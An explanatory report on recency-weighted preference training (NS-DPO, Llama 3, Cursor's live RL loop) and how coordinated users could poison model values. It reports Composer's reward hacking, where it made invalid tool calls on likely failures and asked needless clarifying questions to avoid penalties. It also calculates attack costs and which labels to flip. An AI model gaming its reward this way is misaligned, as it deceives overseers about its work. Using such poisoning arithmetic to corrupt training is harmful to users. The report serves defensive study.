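# Recency-weighted preference training and its exposure to value poisoning

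## What are recency-weighted preference training and value poisoning?

Recency-weighted preference training trains AI language models on human feedback, giving newer feedback more weight than older feedback so that the model keeps up with people's changing preferences. Value poisoning is an attack in which someone injects or alters feedback to change what the model favours across many situations. The two are connected because recent feedback gets extra weight even when an attacker supplied it.

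A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant, a phase they call post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this phase into instruction tuning, preference tuning on human judgements of the model's answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. This report concerns preference tuning, which by Lambert's account mostly governs style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Anything resembling values would presumably be among those preferences.

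### From a comparison to a training signal

The raw material is the preference comparison: a person sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Most developers turn these picks into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a score r, usually called its reward, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

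The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. The formula also lets us estimate score gaps from votes. If 70 people in 100 pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

A reward model extends this to responses that nobody has compared. Developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. A comparison pulls harder on the scores when the current scores predict it badly. If the model already scores A two points above B, another vote for A pulls with a strength of 0.12 and a vote for B with 0.88, about seven times as much. Newcomers who disagree with a settled model therefore change it quickly at first,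 then more slowly as its scores move towards their preferences.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the expected reward, or average score, of its responses, minus a penalty for departing from a fixed earlier model, the reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities lie from the reference model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a language model trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

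Their own method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The best model under the penalised objective has a known form: its probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref), where π is the new model's probability and π_ref the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the two models' probabilities:

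−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

This expression still contains the penalty, and β sets its strength. Suppose 70 per cent of raters pick A and training runs to the optimum. With β at 1, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 7/3 compared with the reference model. With β at 0.1, the setting that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives for Meta's Llama 3, they rise by a factor of (7/3)^10, or nearly 4,800. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so this figure is a theoretical limit. Still, a modest majority among raters can become a nearly fixed preference in the model. The penalty also limits only how far the model moves from its reference. If a developer uses each updated model as the reference for the next update, the penalty restrains each update but not the total change across them.

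### Weighting feedback by its age

These formulas don't depend on when a person made a comparison. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that if preferences shifted during data collection, ordinary DPO therefore treats the shift as labelling noise and gives outdated comparisons as much weight as recent ones.

To do better, a developer needs dated comparisons, which often already exist. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its earlier Llama 2 models in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Later batches were generally larger, so a recent week counted for more than an early one even without a rule favoring recent data.

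The smoothest rule is an exponential discount, which multiplies each comparison's loss by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every time step of age. In Son and colleagues' version, a comparison from step t has weight γ^(T−t−1) when training at step T, so the newest data counts in full. A sliding window instead keeps the last few steps at full weight and drops everything older. Training only on the latest batch is a sliding window one collection round long.

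An example shows how they differ. Each week for five weeks, 100 people compare a short answer with a long one. Thirty choose the short answer in each of the first three weeks, and 70 do in each of the last two.

| Rule | Weights, week 1 to week 5 | Weighted share for the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 46% |
| Exponential discount, γ = 0.5 | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 61% |
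| Sliding window of three weeks | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 57% |
| Latest batch only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 70% |

Without weighting, the model still favours long answers two weeks after most raters changed their minds. Under all the recency rules, it favours short answers instead. A γ of 0.5 is steep but keeps the arithmetic easy. At 0.95, a comparison takes between 13 and 14 steps to lose half its weight.

It is hard to choose how fast a learner should forget old data, even when nobody is attacking. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) studies this problem in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a reward. The standard sliding-window algorithm uses only the most recent observations. A short window discards stale observations quickly but loses useful ones too, while a long window can keep misleading observations from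 before a change. The paper proves that no window length gives this algorithm the best possible long-run performance, even when the rewards change at most once.

Latest-batch training is the form with a clear industrial example, Llama 3. The model went through six rounds of post-training, and in each round Meta ran DPO only on the latest batches of preference data. Meta's stated reason was that comparisons between recent models' responses better matched what the current model would write, not that tastes had changed. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, then used it to pick the best of some 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt for supervised training. Because only the DPO stage was limited to the latest batches, any estimate of an attacker's influence has to specify the stage.

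### What value poisoning is, and what it is not

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Value poisoning is data poisoning that works through feedback and targets what a model favours. The best-known precedent in a conversational system is Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016, and it updated itself from its exchanges with users. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. NIST notes that the attackers in this and similar cases relied on continuous updating. Tay is a precedent for the exposure more than for the method, because it did not learn from preference comparisons collected and processed in batches.

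People often confuse value poisoning with backdoors, also called trojans. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training; NIST's example is a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier output the label the attacker wants. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it passes ordinary tests. A model with poisoned values needs no trigger and gives the altered answer to anyone who raises the subject. Testers can therefore measure the change, but they may not recognise it as the result of an attack.

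Ordinary labelling error is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because preference data is already messy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and ambiguous instructions. Two reasonable annotators may also disagree. An attack differs from error in that its votes consistently favour one response. For example, raters might prefer response A to response B in 70 of 100 comparisons before 41 more are added. If the new raters choose at random, A keeps about 64 per cent of the total, and no number of random votes will put B ahead on average. If all 41 choose B, B wins by 71 to 70.

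A reviewer who looks at those 41 records one at a time has little evidence to judge them by. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned comparisons, since each may express an unusual preference. Unlike a picture of a dog labeled as a cat, a false preference for B comes with nothing a reviewer can check it against. Recency weighting makes the problem harder because it is designed to treat a consistent recent departure from older feedback as new information instead of noise, and a coordinated group can produce such a departure.

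Value poisoning also differs from misleading a model through a prompt. In what NIST calls prompt injection, an attacker inserts untrusted text into the input of a model already in use. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without the planted text is unaffected. Value poisoning does change the weights, so it affects users who never saw anything the attacker wrote. The two are easy to confuse because a poisoner may also write manipulative prompts, but only to obtain responses worth rating.

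### The attacker's powers

The attacker considered here is a coordinated group of ordinary users. They can open accounts, write prompts and rate the responses they get, but they cannot edit stored data, write the responses themselves or change the model's weights directly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same kind of attacker, except that it is a single user. The paper also notes that providers often train on ratings from everyday users as well as paid annotators, which gives such a group a way to influence the model. A rating may be a choice between two responses or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one, and training methods exist for both.

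Because the group cannot write responses itself, it can reward only what it can get the model to produce, and rewarding an answer the model already gives every time teaches the model almost nothing. Many poisoning studies assume a more powerful attacker. In Wu and colleagues' study, the attacker flips a limited number of stored preference labels and, in the strongest setting, knows the entire dataset and the model's architecture. Such an attacker might gain access by signing up as an annotator on a crowdwork site, bribing existing annotators or infecting a rater's device with malware.

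Paid annotators can have additional powers. Those who worked on Llama 3 could edit the response they had chosen, which put their own words into the training data. An attacker who controls the whole dataset can write the prompts, responses and ratings, so an experiment with such an attacker gives an upper bound on what ordinary users could achieve with the same amount of data. An attacker who flips labels is not necessarily stronger than the group of users, because someone else selects the prompts.

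### What counts as a value

"Values" here means consistent choices over many prompts, which can be measured. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show one way to measure them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in swapped order, then fitted a score to every outcome using a model closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. If one set of scores predicts the choices well, the preferences are consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices.

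Mazeika and colleagues conclude that such models have values in a meaningful sense. Researchers can use the measurement without accepting that conclusion. However, it relies on stated choices, and a model that picks one option in a questionnaire may act differently during a long task. A thorough test would therefore also include open-ended requests.

By this standard, a model that has learned to repeat a false sentence about an invented animal has acquired only a bad fact or a phrase. A model's values have changed if, for example, it used to side with privacy over convenience in 60 of 100 differently worded dilemmas and now does so in 30, whichever option comes first, and the attackers never used any of those prompts. Mazeika and colleagues also warn against equating a reward model with the values of the language model it helps to train. Corrupted reward scores are a step towards changing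 the language model's values, but evidence of the change has to come from that model's own choices.

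## Who gives recent feedback more weight, and what do they gain?

A model trained on years of stored comparisons can learn preferences that people no longer hold, or the preferences of people who no longer use the product. Recency weighting addresses this by giving newer comparisons more influence. Son and colleagues attribute shifts in preference data to new information, changes in who supplies the ratings, and social influence.

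Old comparisons can become misleading in different ways. After a programming library changes, an answer that raters rightly preferred two years ago may contain code that no longer runs. If a product spreads from programmers to schoolteachers, its users may on average have less of a preference for terse answers, even though no individual has changed their mind.

Individuals sometimes change their answers within days, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 pairs within two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in a shuffled layout so that people wouldn't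 recognise them. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Among participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, prediction errors grew over time, the pattern that would justify training on more recent data.

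Some participants, however, seem to have simplified their reasoning and considered fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied in ways that looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. Choices alone don't show which kind of change occurred, and a discount factor gives the latest answer the most weight in either case.

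People's standards can drift even within one sitting. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes a way to train agents on scores that people give while watching them act. It groups ten consecutive scores, covering about five seconds, and turns them into comparisons only within the group, on the assumption that a person's standard holds steady for that long. The method can therefore learn from both early and late scores without comparing them to each other. This is an alternative to discounting older feedback, though discounting is among the simplest responses to drift to add to existing training.

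### How NS-DPO discounts old comparisons

Son and colleagues call their method Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization, or NS-DPO. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model and lets the rewards depend on the time step t:

P(A beats B at step t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

The method uses comparisons from steps 1 to T − 1 to estimate rewards only at the present step, T. It treats older comparisons as weaker evidence of those rewards, multiplying the DPO loss term for a comparison from step t by γ^(T−t−1). As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss. The reference model stays the same throughout.

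Ordinary DPO already gives more weight to votes that disagree with the model's ranking, and the discount adds to this effect. When the model scores A two points above B, a vote for B has about seven times the weight of a vote for A. If the vote for A is 14 steps older, a γ of 0.95 roughly halves its weight, and the ratio rises to about 15.

### What the theory guarantees

The right discount depends on how much preferences have moved. Son and colleagues describe the best model for each step by a list of d numbers, θ_t, and assume a cap on the total distance that this list travels. They call the cap the variation budget, B_T:

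‖θ_2 − θ_1‖ + ‖θ_3 − θ_2‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

Because the distances add up, one jump of length 1 uses as much of the budget as 100 moves of length 0.01. The theory therefore covers both sudden and gradual change. Its recommended discount factor is

γ = 1 − √(B_T / (dT))

The paper's synthetic test has eight parameters and 100 time steps, and the true preferences make a quarter turn during the middle third. They travel a distance of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of roughly 0.94, so a comparison loses half its weight in about 11 steps. Four times as much drift would lower γ to about 0.87 and cut that period to about five steps. Accuracy was not very sensitive to γ in the test, staying above 80 per cent for every value between 0.5 and 0.97. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length, because a long one included comparisons from before the change and a short one slowed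 training.

The main theorem bounds the regret, meaning the expected reward of the best model for present preferences minus that of the trained model. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

d × √B_T × n^(−1/4)

where n is the number of comparisons. The proof splits the error in two. Learning error comes from having a limited number of noisy votes, and tracking error comes from old votes that reflect old preferences. A higher γ makes use of more votes, which reduces the learning error's contribution to the bound, but it also lets in more outdated ones. The recommended value is a compromise.

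Adapting to changing preferences takes more data. For a fixed amount of drift, halving the bound requires 16 times as much data, compared with four times as much for standard methods that assume constant preferences and achieve a rate of n^(−1/2). The formula also implies that the bound shrinks only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of n. If preferences drift steadily and data arrives steadily, the bound gets worse as the dataset grows.

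The theorem also assumes that the developer knows B_T and that there is some data from every time step. It applies to log-linear models, in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features, and not to a language model whose internal features change during training.

The variation budget limits how far preferences move, regardless of who moves them. The theorem treats each vote as a sample of the true preferences at that step. If a coordinated group casts enough votes to change the overall result, the theorem does not distinguish the group's votes from the public's, and a model that follows the altered result closely counts as a success. A developer who estimated the budget from such data would also see more drift and might choose a lower γ, which would give the newest votes still more weight. Son and colleagues don't consider attackers, so these points about value poisoning are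 an inference from their assumptions.

### What the experiments found

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta, using simulated changes in preference. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the trained model's implied score was higher for the currently preferred response. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

The first test imitated a slow shift in public opinion. It used a dataset recording how often people in different countries choose each answer to questions about global issues. The researchers drew preferences from the US figures for the first 33 of 100 time steps, then gradually shifted to the figures for Germany, Japan or Brazil, which they used alone for the last third. They kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, and tested the model on questions not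 used in training. NS-DPO scored above 60 per cent for all three countries, against about 55 per cent for methods that ignore time. Telling the model the time step in the prompt, without discounting older preferences, barely helped.

In a second test, the preferences changed suddenly. Two existing reward models replaced human raters, one labelling the comparisons before a switch at step 51, 66 or 81 and the other labelling those after it. The training set had 10,000 comparisons, and the researchers varied the proportion on which the two labellers disagreed from 50 to 100 per cent. When the labellers disagreed on no more than 70 per cent, NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well. With more disagreement and a late switch, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences because most of the data still reflected them, and NS-DPO outperformed it by up to 20 points.

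The researchers set γ to 0.95 in this test, which is enough to work out how much weight the new labels carried:

| Labels switch at step | New labels' share of the data | New labels' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, a fifth of the data outweighs the other four fifths. Son and colleagues present this as successful adaptation, which it is when opinions have really changed. But the late switch has the same form as an attack in which a minority of new labels overrides an older majority. This comparison is an interpretation, since the test involved no attacker. It is also imperfect, because every label after the switch came from the new source, whereas during an attack genuine users would still supply some of the recent data.

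The third test came closest to a change of values. A helpfulness score determined the early labels and a safety score determined the later ones, on prompts where the two often conflict. NS-DPO again beat ordinary DPO, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But for the sudden switches, the researchers calculated γ from the known date of the change, which a developer wouldn't have. The weighting also favours newer labels regardless of their content, so if the labels had changed from safety to helpfulness, it would have favoured the later, less cautious answers.

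Son and colleagues also ran the method on data in which preferences never changed, and it matched ordinary DPO. A developer who isn't sure whether preferences are drifting therefore seems to lose nothing by discounting, which is a strong practical argument for it. The result may depend on having plenty of data. By the usual formula for weighted averages, 100 equal steps discounted at 0.95 are about as precise as 39 counted in full. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 3,900, which may be ample for general preferences, but a topic with only 50 comparisons would have the equivalent of about 19.

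A single γ also discounts everyone's feedback at the same rate, including that of people whose preferences haven't changed. *PEARL* (2026) studies the case where only some users change. In one simulation, 75 per cent of users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. Every method did much worse during the change. PEARL then recovered steadily, overtook a greedy baseline in the fourth round and finished 3.6 points ahead in the tenth. But the simulated users' preferences really had changed, so the test doesn't show whether such a method would resist feedback that fakes a change.

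### Training on users' reactions within hours

The fastest commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It first trained this way on Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions as they work. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25 per cent. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

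Cursor uses fresh data because its training method estimates how to improve a model from that model's own actions, and the estimate is valid only for the version that took them. After each update, Cursor needs to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it, which took one and a half to two hours for Tab. This reason for preferring recent data, like Meta's reason for training Llama 3 on the latest batches, doesn't depend on tastes having changed.

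Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
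3. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own programming benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version, whose interactions supply the next round of data.

NS-DPO keeps old comparisons in the dataset at a reduced weight, so a developer who finds a bad batch can delete it and train again. Cursor's loop instead starts each round from the model produced by the previous one. Old feedback gets little or no direct weight in the new round, but its effects stay in the model until later training reverses them or Cursor goes back to an earlier version.

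Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response delay fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures measure the benefit of the whole loop and don't separate the value of recent feedback from the value of learning from real users in general.

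The loop also taught Composer two unwanted habits. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing the job better. The first arose because Cursor was discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

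The second case involved the reward for editing code. Composer couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

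Neither case involved an attacker, but the second shows that this kind of loop can change a general habit, not just the answers to particular questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such problems easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. That is plausible for accidental faults, but the argument is weaker for value poisoning, where some users would be trying to produce the unwanted behaviour and would reward it.

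User feedback is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress. This offers some protection against poisoning, because a small group would supply only a small part of each batch. The company was also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If it trained a version only on one organisation's feedback, each person there would have far more influence over it.

### Is this still how the models are trained?

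Daily Dose of DS, a tutorial site, dates Cursor's description of the five-hour cycle to March 2026. Cursor and its models have changed a good deal since then, and the company has announced that it now belongs to SpaceX.

It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement to harder artificial tasks, 25 times as many as for Composer 2, and to written hints inserted where the model went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with AI agents. User behaviour thus still shapes the models, but training on a large stored dataset differs from updating a model every few hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training the next model on curated and model-generated data, followed by reinforcement learning on a wide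 range of tasks. The companies don't mention the cycle in any of these announcements, even to say that it has ended.

Cursor's loop was unusual even at the time. According to Cursor's post on Tab, most other providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgements and release a new model only every few months. User ratings can still enter those slower releases, as they did in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A slower schedule gives a developer more time to inspect the feedback before it affects anyone, but it doesn't by itself reduce the weight of the newest feedback, as Meta's latest-batch training of Llama 3 shows.

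## How much influence does the weighting give an attacker?

Recency weighting can cut the number of false comparisons an attack needs by a factor of 50 or more, but it doesn't lower the share of incoming feedback that attackers must supply to keep a preference reversed. Both results come from arithmetic on a simplified case, using the discounted loss from Son and colleagues' NS-DPO. The calculation isn't from their paper or any other published study, and a real language model could respond differently.

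### Outvoting the honest users

Suppose that every comparison concerns the same prompt and the same two responses, A and B. The model then has one number to learn, the score gap z = r(A) − r(B). Let W_A be the total weight of the comparisons that favour A, and W_B the total weight of those that favour B. The discounted loss becomes

L(z) = −W_A log σ(z) − W_B log σ(−z)

Its lowest point is where the slope is zero, which gives

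σ(z) = W_A / (W_A + W_B)

The fitted probability that A beats B is therefore A's share of the total weight, so B overtakes A once W_B exceeds W_A.

Now let attackers add comparisons that all favour B. Their weighted share, s, is their part of the total weight on this question. If a fraction p of the honest weight favours A, then B's part of the total is s + (1 − s)(1 − p). This exceeds one half when

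s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If 70 per cent of honest weight favours A, the attackers need more than 2/7 of the total weight, or about 28.6 per cent. Closer questions are easier to reverse. The threshold is 9.1 per cent when 55 per cent of honest weight favours A, and 44.4 per cent when 90 per cent does. The discount factor γ doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how many comparisons and how much time the attackers need to reach the threshold.

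### Effective memory

For a long history, the exponential weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026), a paper on learning from changing time series, calls this sum the effective memory length and gives it as 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

At γ = 0.95 the effective memory is 20 steps. A developer may have stored years of comparisons, but together they weigh only as much as 20 steps counted in full, and the newest 13.5 steps hold half of that weight. (The 39 steps mentioned earlier measured how precise a discounted average is. Attackers have to outvote the total weight, which is 20.)

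Son and colleagues' recommended discount gives an effective memory of √(dT / B_T) steps, where B_T is the variation budget. In their synthetic test, that is about 16 steps. A developer who budgets for four times as much drift halves the memory, and so halves the honest weight that attackers have to overcome. If preferences drift at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to T, and the effective memory stays the same however long the developer collects data.

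### A burst on the newest step

Suppose a history has 1,000 steps, each with 100 honest comparisons, of which 70 favour A and 30 favour B. A leads by 40 comparisons per step, or 40 per cent of the total honest weight. To put B ahead, a group that injects all its false comparisons into the newest step, where each has a weight of 1, needs their total weight to exceed that 40 per cent.

With equal weights, the honest comparisons have a total weight of 100,000, and the group needs about 40,000 false ones. At γ = 0.95, that total falls to 2,000, and the group needs about 800.

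| Rule | Total weight, in full steps | False comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 4,000 |
| γ = 0.95 | 20 | 800 |
| γ = 0.87 | 7.7 | 308 |
| Latest batch only | 1 | 40 |

A sliding window of 20 steps gives the same result as γ = 0.95. Llama 3's reward model was close to the first row of the table, and its DPO stage was close to the last.

The discount also keeps the number of false comparisons attackers need from rising as the dataset grows. With equal weights, they need 4,000 in a burst after 100 steps and 400,000 after 10,000. At γ = 0.95, they need about 800 in both cases.

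Research on undiscounted data gives some support for the first half of that contrast. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) studies attackers who add comparisons to an existing dataset to produce a chosen target model. It proves that, for DPO, an attacker can do this with a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the dataset. This is an upper bound, so a cleverer attack might need fewer. The paper's lower bound weakens as the dataset grows and eventually rules nothing out. The attacker it studies is also stronger than a group of ordinary users, since it knows the whole training setup and can construct pairs of responses that differ in any way.

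Averaged reputation scores behave similarly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain-based system for rating AI agents. If ratings are capped, the number of top ratings needed to push an agent's average past a given threshold grows in proportion to the number of ratings it already has. Without a cap, a single extreme rating is enough. Preference comparisons resemble capped ratings because no vote can count for more than one. Recency weighting keeps that cap but reduces the weight of existing votes.

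A burst of 800 comparisons is far smaller than 40,000, but it is conspicuous because the newest step would contain 900 comparisons instead of the usual 100, and attackers would supply 89 per cent of them. Son and colleagues' theorem assumes that the number of comparisons per step stays between fixed limits, and a large burst could break that assumption. If the developer gave each step the same total weight however many comparisons it contained, the newest step would hold only 5 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.95, so no burst confined to one step could reverse the majority.

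### A sustained attack

Suppose the developer does hold the volume steady, by sampling 100 comparisons from whatever users send in at each step. The attackers supply a fraction f of the sample throughout the latest k of the 1,000 steps. Their weighted share is f multiplied by the part of the total weight that falls in those k steps, so they succeed when

f × k/1,000 > 2/7 with equal weights, or f × (1 − γ^k) > 2/7 with a discount

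Attackers who supply half of each step's comparisons need 572 steps with equal weights and 17 at γ = 0.95.

| Attackers' share of each step | Steps, equal weights | Steps, γ = 0.95 | False comparisons, equal weights | False comparisons, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 286 | 7 | 28,600 | 700 |
| 50% | 572 | 17 | 28,600 | 850 |
| 40% | 715 | 25 | 28,600 | 1,000 |
| 30% | 953 | 60 | 28,590 | 1,800 |
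| 25% | never | never | – | – |

The totals for equal weights are lower than the 40,000 in the burst example because here each false comparison replaces an honest one. They hardly vary with the pace of the attack, since every comparison counts the same whenever it arrives. With a discount, a slow attack takes more false comparisons than a fast one, because the attackers' early comparisons lose weight along with the honest ones.

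If the attack began after 1,000 clean steps, attackers who controlled half of each new step would need 1,334 more steps under equal weights. At γ = 0.95 they would still need 17, because almost nothing from before the attack would matter.

The last row of the table holds for every way of weighting by age. The overall weighted share is an average of the attackers' shares in the individual steps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If the attackers stay below 2/7 in every step, they stay below 2/7 overall under a discount, a sliding window, latest-batch training or no weighting at all. This is the main protection that recency weighting leaves intact. A developer with 100 honest comparisons per step on a question like this one is safe from reversal by a group that never adds more than 39 per step.

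With a quarter of each step's comparisons, such a group can still eventually raise B's share of the weight from 30 to 47.5 per cent. This shrinks A's lead in score from 0.85 to 0.10, so the model's clear preference for A nearly disappears. At γ = 0.95, B's share reaches 46.7 per cent after 60 steps, compared with 31 per cent under equal weights.

Once B is ahead, keeping it there takes the same number of false comparisons under both rules, provided honest users keep supplying 100 comparisons per step. Those honest comparisons add 40 to A's lead at each step, so the attackers must add 40 false ones, which is 2/7 of the resulting 140. If the attackers stop, their false comparisons lose their effect sooner under a discount. A burst of twice the minimum size would keep B ahead for 13 more steps at γ = 0.95 and for about 1,000 under equal weights.

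Forgetting can also force an attacker to do more manipulation. Yang, Liu and Lai's *Stochastic Bandits with Non-stationary Rewards* studies attacks on a bandit algorithm that periodically discards what it has learned and restarts. After each restart the algorithm tries all its options again, so the attacker has to spoil the rewards of the good ones again. Even so, the attacks made the algorithm choose the target option almost every time, while the total manipulation grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the bound on total manipulation grew as T^0.88 for an attacker who knew when the restarts would happen and T^0.91 for one who didn't.

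That attacker doesn't need a fixed share because it can alter every reward the algorithm receives, and because the algorithm mostly stops trying the other options. Ordinary users can't alter other people's votes. But a language model trained on its own responses might also stop producing A once B has won, which would leave honest users with few chances to vote for A. The 2/7 threshold assumes that they keep voting. In a loop like Cursor's, where users rate whatever the current version produces, an attacker who had already succeeded might need a smaller share to keep B ahead. This is an inference from the bandit result, and neither Cursor nor the bandit study tested it.

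### Which labels are most valuable to corrupt?

The same advantage appears when we look at training one label at a time. The gradient of the loss determines the direction and size of each small step in training, so an attacker who can edit stored labels cares how much reversing one label changes the gradient.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, answer this for log-linear DPO, where the features are fixed. Let Δψ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let z be the score gap that the model currently implies in favour of the chosen response. The comparison's gradient is

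−β σ(−z) Δψ

Reversing the label changes it to

+β σ(z) Δψ

The difference between the two is β[σ(z) + σ(−z)]Δψ. Since σ(z) and σ(−z) always add up to 1, the difference is βΔψ, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. In the earlier example, votes for A and B pulled in opposite directions with strengths of 0.12 and 0.88, so changing one into the other moves the total pull by 1, as it would at any other score gap.

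NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's gradient by its discount. Combining the two results, which neither paper does, gives a shift of

γ^(T−t−1) β Δψ

for a label from step t. If two comparisons have the same feature difference, the newer one is always worth more to the attacker. At γ = 0.95, reversing a label from the newest step does about ten times as much as reversing one that is 45 steps old, and nearly 170 times as much as one 100 steps old.

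In the 1,000-step example, each reversed label takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so with equal weights an attacker must reverse 20,001 of the 100,000 labels to give B a majority. At γ = 0.95, an attacker who starts with the newest step and works backwards needs to reverse only 460. Reversing all 63,000 labels for A in the oldest 900 steps would shift the weighted vote less than reversing nine in the newest step.

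Ordinary users can only add votes, so they get only part of the effect of reversing one. A new vote for B pulls the model towards B but doesn't remove an honest vote for A. When the model scores A two points above B, the new vote has 88 per cent of the effect of a reversal. When the scores are level, it has half.

Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of label reversals an attacker needs. Let g† be the gradient that the clean data would produce if the model had already reached the attacker's target. Its magnitude measures how strongly the clean data would push the model away from that target. Because the paper limits the length of each feature vector to 1, one reversal can offset at most 2β of this magnitude, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals. Discounting weakens this guarantee because it shrinks the clean data's contribution to g†, while a label from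 the newest step keeps its full effect.

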